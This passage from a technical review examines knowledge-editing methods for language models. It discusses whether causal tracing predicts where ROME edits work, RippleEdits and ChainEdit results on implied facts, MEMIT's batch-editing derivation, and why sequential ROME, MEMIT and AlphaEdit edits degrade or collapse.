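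In the paper's other tests, the choice of layer explained less of the variance, so tracing could have added more. For ROME's paraphrase scores, layer alone explained 27.9% of the variance, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. Layer left nearly three quarters of the variance unexplained, so a ceiling cannot be the reason the gain was small. The regression also allowed the effect of tracing to be positive at some layers and negative at others, so the 2.4-point gain doesn't necessarily mean that edits work better where tracing effects are stronger. When the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores were averaged, the relationship between tracing effect and edit success was somewhat negative at most layers.

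Changing the data or the model made little difference. On zsRE, tracing alone explained 4.2% of the variance in rewrite scores, while the choice of layer explained 79.5%. In GPT-2 XL, tracing explained at most about two percentage points more than the choice of layer alone. Most facts might be spread so widely that every edit hits part of them, so Hase and colleagues also tested the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, tracing added only 0.2 points for ROME. Setting MLP outputs to zero, instead of restoring them, did not predict edit success any better.

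The ceiling therefore weakens the headline number but not the conclusion. A modest relationship could still go undetected in the paraphrase scores, which are based on a couple of prompts per fact and are probably noisy.

On average, causal traces match editing success closely in one newer model but only weakly in another. Park and Jo moved a four-layer editing window through two diffusion models and compared editing success with the traces at each layer. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked far beyond the layers with strong traces. They chose which layers to edit by testing edits directly.

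Other researchers still start with causal tracing when choosing which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) edits the six adjacent layers with the largest total tracing effect. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), a method for removing knowledge, edits outside the early MLP peak in two Llama models because edits at the peak damaged the models' general abilities. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing layers chosen by tracing scored less than half a point higher than editing the last three layers on the three standard measures, but four points higher on a finer-grained test of generalization.

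### Carrying, storing and overriding

Hase and colleagues do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. They think that it answers a different question from editing, and their results make more sense if we separate three things:

- A hidden state *carries* a fact if later layers can get the answer from it.
- Weights *store* a fact if the model depends on them to supply it.
- Weights can *override* a fact if changing them makes the model give another answer, wherever the original came from.

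Causal tracing gives evidence about which hidden states carry a fact, and a rewrite score measures how well an edit overrides the model's original answer. Neither directly measures where the fact is stored. Even the erasure test has this limit, because an edit in one layer can suppress an answer that another layer supplies.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the model gathers over five or ten other layers, before or after it. They sum this up as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to the 2022 paper's conjecture that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact. That conjecture would partly predict their result, since if the middle layers are interchangeable, tracing a fact should not help in choosing which of them to edit. However, it doesn't explain the high rewrite scores at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J. The conjecture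 also undermines the argument from editing, because if any middle layer can accept a new fact, a successful edit at one of them cannot confirm that the old fact was stored there.

Hase and colleagues also draw the opposite lesson from the work by Zhao and colleagues that the conjecture rests on. They cite it as showing that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage. They therefore find their own hypothesis puzzling, since later layers should depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones.

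Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, propose a mechanism involving an MLP's down-projection matrix $W$. The vector entering $W$ has more dimensions than the one leaving it, so $W$ maps many input directions to zero. In GPT-2 small, these directions span a subspace with at least three quarters of the input dimensions.

Let $x_E$ and $x_C$ be the input vectors for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Choose a direction $u$ along which they differ but which $W$ sends to zero, and a perpendicular direction $d$ along which they are equal but which could change the answer. Neither direction helps the model tell the two landmarks' cities apart. Now replace the component of $x_E$ along $(u+d)/\sqrt{2}$ with that of $x_C$. The output of the MLP changes by

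$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[u^T(x_C - x_E)\big]\,Wd.$$

The difference between the landmarks comes from $u$, and the effect on the answer comes from $d$. The intervention connects them, opening a normally dormant pathway. On a separate task about names, the researchers found a direction that had a strong effect even after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, which cannot have stored anything.

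A ROME edit works similarly. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely imitated ROME's edits with interventions along a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction that $W$ sends to zero, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. They therefore expect rank-one edits to work in any MLP between the layers that identify the subject and those that read out the answer, whether or not that MLP recalls the fact. ROME normally edits this model at layer 18, just before the layers where the match is close, and they did not test paraphrases. Still, their account is the best available explanation of why editing succeeds in so many places.

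A single example from Benz and colleagues is consistent with this. They converted the hidden states of GPT-2 XL into word predictions at each layer for the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". In the original model, "South" (for South Africa) became the top prediction at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was the top prediction by layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced one stored birthplace with another, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. Causal tracing pointed to layer 7 for this prompt, and editing there gave similar results.

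### Edits at random locations

A direct way to test the argument is to make the best possible edit in places that nobody has reason to think are special. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) did this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method, Inference-Time Intervention, used simple classifiers to find the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones. Shifting those activations in the "true" direction made the model's answers more truthful.

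Wang and Veitch applied the same kind of shift to 16 random heads, repeated this 16 times, and found that the selected heads did far better ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). This may be weaker evidence for the selected heads than it first looked, because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the shift, so the shift may be poor wherever the classifier is poor.

They therefore trained the edit itself, using pairs of true and false answers to the same question and allowing changes only at the chosen heads. Trained edits at the 16 selected heads were about as good as fine-tuning the whole model, but trained edits at the 16 random heads often were too. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched full fine-tuning, though the classifiers had not rated any of those five highly. The selected heads kept only a small advantage on multiple-choice questions.

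The experiment does not show that facts lack a location in MLPs, because truthfulness is a broad tendency rather than a single fact, and the edits changed attention heads. It is a counterexample to the general inference that a successful edit shows where something was stored. It also raises a doubt about the layer sweep in GPT-2 XL, because the peak at layer 18 might partly reflect where ROME's particular method works well, and a better editing method might flatten it.

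Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, question whether these methods find and change facts at all. They applied the same tools to grammar. In BERT, an older language model, they traced the choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" to two neurons, which made it about as localized as facts were. Suppressing the neurons shifted the probabilities but reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. Their causal traces showed no separation between early and late sites for grammatical prompts or for many factual prompts.

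ROME could also edit grammar, but only narrowly. After an edit that made "is" follow "The authors near the taxi drivers", GPT-2 XL still used plural verbs with "The pilots". Factual edits had similar gaps. A model edited to recommend a lawyer for a toothache still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

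The Ottawa example is weaker evidence than it seems, because Meng and colleagues had already said that GPT stores the two directions of a fact separately and that changing both takes two edits. The toothache example is harder to dismiss, since both prompts ask for the same thing in the same direction. Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about the traces but reject their suggestion that understanding a mechanism may not help to change it. Niu and colleagues think the mistake is studying MLPs without the rest of the circuit.

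### A different way of choosing the location

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) also defend localization, but of a different kind. They argue that methods such as causal tracing, which measure only the effect on the final answer, tend to pick out components that extract a fact and put it into words. They looked instead for the MLPs that add the fact to the subject's representation. For 1,567 athletes, they trained classifiers to identify each athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the layers where the sport rapidly became readable. For CounterFact, they first identified the components that write the answer directly, then the MLPs that feed them.

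The experiments edited Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B by fine-tuning selected components, not with ROME. Each edit gave 16 or 64 athletes a new sport. Edits to the fact-lookup MLPs carried over best to multiple-choice questions, beating edits to every other location by more than 40% in accuracy on the new answer. On CounterFact, these edits also did best on multiple-choice questions, with slightly fewer side effects on similar subjects.

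In the test most relevant to storage, the researchers retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and then asked about the other half. If an edit has only blocked the route to a fact, restoring the route should bring back facts that were not in the retraining data. After edits guided by causal tracing, as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information returned, compared with about 20% after edits in the fact-lookup MLPs. Classifiers could also still identify the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited using causal tracing. The classifier result is somewhat circular, because the researchers had used similar classifiers to choose the fact-lookup layers, but the retraining and multiple-choice tests do not have this problem.

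These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who measured whether an edit changes the answer to a prompt or its paraphrase. Edits at many locations can do that. Location seems to matter more when an edit has to survive a new question format or further training, so whether edits work best where a model stores a fact may depend on what "work" means. The retraining evidence is narrow, though, because it comes from facts about athletes and three sports. On CounterFact, retraining recovered almost nothing wherever the edit had been made, so the test could not be used to compare locations.

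## Implied facts, large batches and long sequences of edits

Most of the edits described so far changed a single fact. But changing one fact often implies changes to others, and keeping a model up to date would take thousands of edits, made together or over time. ROME has problems with implied facts, large batches and long sequences of edits.

### Facts that follow from an edit

The edited subject's key activates ROME's update, so the two directions of a fact need separate edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe the same limit in MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, using the example of "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". When a prompt names Apple instead of Cook, the key at the last subject token is Apple's, and the new association has little effect.

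*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether an edit also changes the other facts it should and leaves the rest alone. One example edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is a sibling of Carminowe, because the relation is symmetric |
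| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person |

The benchmark contains 4,000 edits: 2,000 recent true facts, 1,000 false facts about random entities and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits, and only on test questions for which the model had the necessary knowledge beforehand. Existing editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, still averaged only 38–66% accuracy across models. Accuracy on subject aliasing was higher, at 86.8% or more in every setting.

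Logical generalization was much harder, and the results varied widely. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for random entities and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because popular entities have more related facts that need to change. The filtering may also contribute. For GPT-J, it kept about 34% of the test questions on random entities and 76% of those on popular ones, so the two scores cover rather different selections of questions.

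A much simpler method beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA 7B. Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". The model can therefore often work out the consequences of a fact in its prompt, which suggests that ROME fails because of how it inserts the fact, not because the model is generally unable to reason. ROME's failures on LLaMA fit this reading, since in most of them the edit disturbed the related fact without correcting it. The old answer survived in only 20.5% of the failures. In 45% the model gave a non-answer such as "unknown", and in the rest it produced a wrong object or unrelated text.

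Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a property that predicts which related facts will follow an edit. For an edited fact $x$ and a related fact $y$, each written as a question $q$ and its answer $a$, they computed

$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big).$$

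Each gradient shows how changes to the parameters would raise or lower the probability of an answer. If the two gradients point the same way, a small step that makes one answer more likely should do the same for the other. Qin and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B and found correlations of up to 0.85 between the similarity of the two gradients and success on the related fact. They do not claim a causal link. Their data fall into two clusters, which can produce a high correlation even if the measure predicts little within each cluster.

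Similarity seems to predict how far a change spreads, which is different from whether it should spread. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for a statement and its negation turned out to be very similar. (The paper's abstract links such failures to low similarity, which fits the poor transfer of edits between English and Chinese but not the negation result.)

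In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) first work out the consequences of an edit, then insert them as further edits. They mined rules from Wikidata, such as "a person's mother is the spouse of that person's father", and kept those that a language model rated as generally true. Suppose an edit makes Carol the father of Alice. By the rule, Alice's mother is Carol's spouse. The model gives the spouse's name as "Mary", and the editor inserts both the new father and the new mother. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, this raised logical generalization from 18.6% to 58.7%, but success on the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%.

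The method needs a rule for every kind of consequence, and some rules are ambiguous. For example, if A and B become siblings, A might take B's father or B might take A's. Dong and colleagues also warn that the number of edits could grow exponentially as the rule set expands. Their result doesn't show that edits spread by themselves. Without the extra edits, a variant of MEMIT scored only 19.5% on logical generalization, even on questions for which the model already knew the intermediate facts.

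### Inserting thousands of facts at once

ROME's constraint admits one new key-value pair. MEMIT instead adds all the new pairs to the list that the matrix has to fit. Let $K_0$ and $M_0$ hold the old keys and values, and $K_1$ and $M_1$ the new ones. The new matrix minimises

$$\|\hat{W}K_0 - M_0\|^2 + \|\hat{W}K_1 - M_1\|^2.$$

As in ROME's derivation, the starting assumption is that the trained matrix $W_0$ is the least-squares solution for the old pairs. With $C_0 = K_0K_0^T$, this means that $M_0K_0^T = W_0C_0$. The solution for the combined list then satisfies

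$$\hat{W}(C_0 + K_1K_1^T) = W_0C_0 + M_1K_1^T.$$

Write $\Delta = \hat{W} - W_0$ for the change in the matrix and $R = M_1 - W_0K_1$ for the gaps between the desired outputs and the current ones. Subtracting $W_0(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)$ from both sides leaves $\Delta(C_0 + K_1K_1^T) = RK_1^T$, and therefore

$$\Delta = RK_1^T(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}.$$

Meng and colleagues estimate $C_0$ from sample text, as for ROME, but multiply the average of $kk^T$ by a constant, typically 15,000. This constant sets the weight of the old associations relative to the new ones.

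ROME forces the new key to return exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones. For a single pair, MEMIT moves the new key's output a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the way to the new value, where $s = k^TC_0^{-1}k$. In the earlier 2 × 2 example, with $C_0 = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, $s$ is 1.25, so the fraction is 56%. The new key returns about $(1, 2.11)$ instead of $(1, 3)$, but the output for the common key shifts by only 0.22, compared with 0.4 under ROME.

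The formula also explains ChainEdit's loss of reliability. MEMIT computes each key from the subject's name alone, so two edits about Alice have the same key but different values. No matrix can map one key to two values, so the least-squares solution is a compromise between them. Dong and colleagues recovered most of the loss with MEMIT-Merge, a version of MEMIT designed for edits that share a subject. With it, 98.2% of the original edits succeeded.

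MEMIT also divides each change among several layers, to keep the change to any one of them small. For GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8, which Meng and colleagues chose by causal tracing (a basis that the previous section gives reasons to doubt). It first searches by gradient descent for a hidden state $z_i$ at layer 8, on the subject's last token, that makes the model predict the new object. Then it edits the layers in ascending order, and the target for layer $l$ includes the share

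$$r_i^l = \frac{z_i - h_i^8}{8 - l + 1}$$

of the gap that remains at layer 8. Layer 3 aims to close a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 takes the remainder. The shares come out roughly equal. After each edit MEMIT runs the model again, because a change in one layer alters the keys in the layers above.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J, MEMIT's overall score was 85.8. ROME, applied one edit at a time, scored 50.3, with efficacy, generalization and specificity all close to 50%, about what a model would score by choosing between the old and new objects at random. MEMIT's specificity was 73.7%, ten points below the unedited model, so the edits had some effect on neighbouring subjects. With only a few edits, ROME generalised better than MEMIT at a small cost in specificity, which Meng and colleagues attribute to ROME's exact constraint. ROME's performance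 started to decline at 32 edits.

### Gradual forgetting and sudden collapse

Batch editing requires all the facts in advance. If they arrive over time, the editor has to update a model that it has already changed. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) applied ROME in this way to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts, and observed two kinds of damage.

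Gradual forgetting began early. New edits still succeeded almost every time, but the model lost some of the earlier ones. Its answers about neighbouring facts got worse, and so did its performance on ordinary language tasks such as sentiment classification. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single update made the model forget nearly everything ROME had inserted and fail the language tasks, and new edits no longer worked.

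Gupta and colleagues call such an update a disabling edit. The same fact broke a fresh model when they inserted it first, so the accumulated changes were not the cause. In their table, a disabling edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit on average, although they describe the difference as three orders of magnitude in the text. When they applied MEMIT, also one fact at a time, GPT-J lasted for about 1,400 edits before collapsing, but the fact that triggered the collapse did not break a fresh model.

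The cause of ROME's disabling edits, which two groups found independently in 2024, was the mix of keys in its original code. With $\bar{k}$ for the averaged key and $k_p$ for the plain key from the bare prompt, the code computed

$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_p)(C^{-1}\bar{k})^T}{(C^{-1}\bar{k})^Tk_p}.$$

If the same key is used in both places, the denominator is $k^TC^{-1}k$, which is positive for any nonzero key. With two different keys, the denominator can be close to zero, which makes the update enormous. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, measured an average denominator of 0.04 for edits that broke GPT-2 XL and 9.60 for normal edits. The numerators differed only by a factor of about two.

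The two keys are usually similar, which is why most edits were harmless. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful cases had a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and its key is quite different from the keys of later tokens. The random prefixes used for averaging move the subject away from the first position, so the averaged key resembles a later token's key and differs from the plain key. Llama 3 and Mistral avoid this problem because their tokenizers put a special token before the text, but they also collapsed when Yang and colleagues removed that token.

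Yang and colleagues' repair, C-ROME, makes the same change as r-ROME. On the harmful cases, the original code raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text) from 69 to as much as 26,085. With C-ROME it stayed below 71. But most of the edits failed, with efficacy on these cases at 5% in GPT-2 XL and 31% in GPT-J. They failed because a prompt that begins with the subject still produces the plain key, while the edit now applies to a different key. Users can work around this by putting random text before the prompt, which raised efficacy to 100% in both models, but success on paraphrases reached only 17% and 33%.

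The repair does not stop gradual forgetting either. *Rebuilding ROME* reports a score of 80.2 for r-ROME after 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, compared with 57.5 for the original code. Specificity was 59.5%, down from 80.6% when each edit started from a fresh model. ROME's score of 50.3 after 10,000 edits dates from before the repair, so some of its 35-point gap with MEMIT was probably due to the faulty code rather than the difference between batch and single edits.

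### How fast the weights drift

AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues published in 2025, protects old knowledge more strictly. It multiplies the update by a projection matrix $P$ with $PK_0 = 0$, so the update leaves the outputs for the old keys unchanged. It also adds the keys of past edits to the matrix that the formula inverts, so new edits disturb earlier ones less.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) retested AlphaEdit on Llama 3 in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, inserting CounterFact facts one at a time. AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT used the same way, but both failed after about 2,000 edits, with losses in edit success and in the model's general language ability. A single batch of 10,000 edits still worked, so the number of facts alone cannot explain the failure.

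The researchers derived upper bounds on the size of the edited weights after $t$ edits. The bounds depend on how the method uses past edits, and a one-dimensional case shows why. Suppose every key is 1, $C_0$ is 1, and the requested change is $r$ for every edit.

| Use of past edits | Bound on weight growth | Total change after 10,000 edits in this case |
|---|---|---|
| None (ROME, MEMIT) | Linear in $t$ | $5{,}000r$ |
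| Past keys enter the inverted matrix (AlphaEdit) | Logarithmic in $t$ | about $8.8r$ |
| Result equals one batch of all edits so far | Constant | about $r$ |

A method that ignores the past adds $r/2$ every time. With past keys in the inverted matrix, edit number $t$ adds $r/(t+1)$, and these shrinking steps sum to roughly a logarithm. The batch solution is $rt/(t+1)$, which never exceeds $r$. To reach it one edit at a time, Liu and colleagues use the update

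$$\Delta_t = \Delta_{t-1} + (r_t - \Delta_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^TA_t^{-1}, \qquad A_t = C_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t}k_ik_i^T.$$

Here $r_t$ is the gap between the desired output and the output of the original weights. The subtracted term is what earlier edits already contribute for this key, so the update corrects only the part of the gap that remains.

The bounds assume that keys and gaps stay below fixed limits. In a model close to collapse, both can grow along with the weights, so a logarithmic bound does not rule out exploding weights, which Liu and colleagues observed under such methods. Their own method computes keys and gaps from a stored copy of the original weights, so growth in the edited weights does not affect them.

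With this method, Qwen3-8B kept 91.3% edit success after 10,000 single CounterFact edits. An edit counts as successful if the new object is the model's top prediction, a stricter standard than the original CounterFact rule. Generality, the same measure on paraphrases, was 49.0%. It had been 54.4% after 1,000 edits, so most of this weakness was present by then. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 70.5%, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits.

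Locality was 8.8%, on a measure whose ceiling is far below 100%. Liu and colleagues count how often the recorded original answer is the model's top prediction on unrelated prompts, and an unedited model often puts some other word first. On Llama 3, an editor called SERAC, which keeps its edits outside the model's weights, scored 21.6% on locality and 0% on edit success. Since SERAC had no apparent effect on the model's answers, its locality score should be near the ceiling. The batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit scored almost as high, at 20.8%. The paper gives no such reference point for Qwen3-8B, where locality fell from 11.3% after 1,000 edits to 8.8% after 10,000, a relative loss of about a fifth.

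The equivalence with batch editing is exact only in theory. A fast version that updates the inverse matrix step by step accumulates rounding errors, and its success on Qwen3-8B was 81.2% after 10,000 edits. The 91.3% comes from a slower version that recalculates the solution from the original weights each time. The paper's favourable running time (9 hours for 10,000 edits on Llama 3, against 15 or more for other methods) is for the fast version. The proof also requires each layer to have its own fixed targets, which is not the case in MEMIT's layer-by-layer scheme. When Liu and colleagues tried their update with that scheme, success ranged from 89.7% to 93.8%, depending on how they computed the targets, compared with 92.1% for a true batch.

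None of these long-sequence tests covers implied facts. Liu and colleagues list reasoning from edited facts among the problems that remain open.
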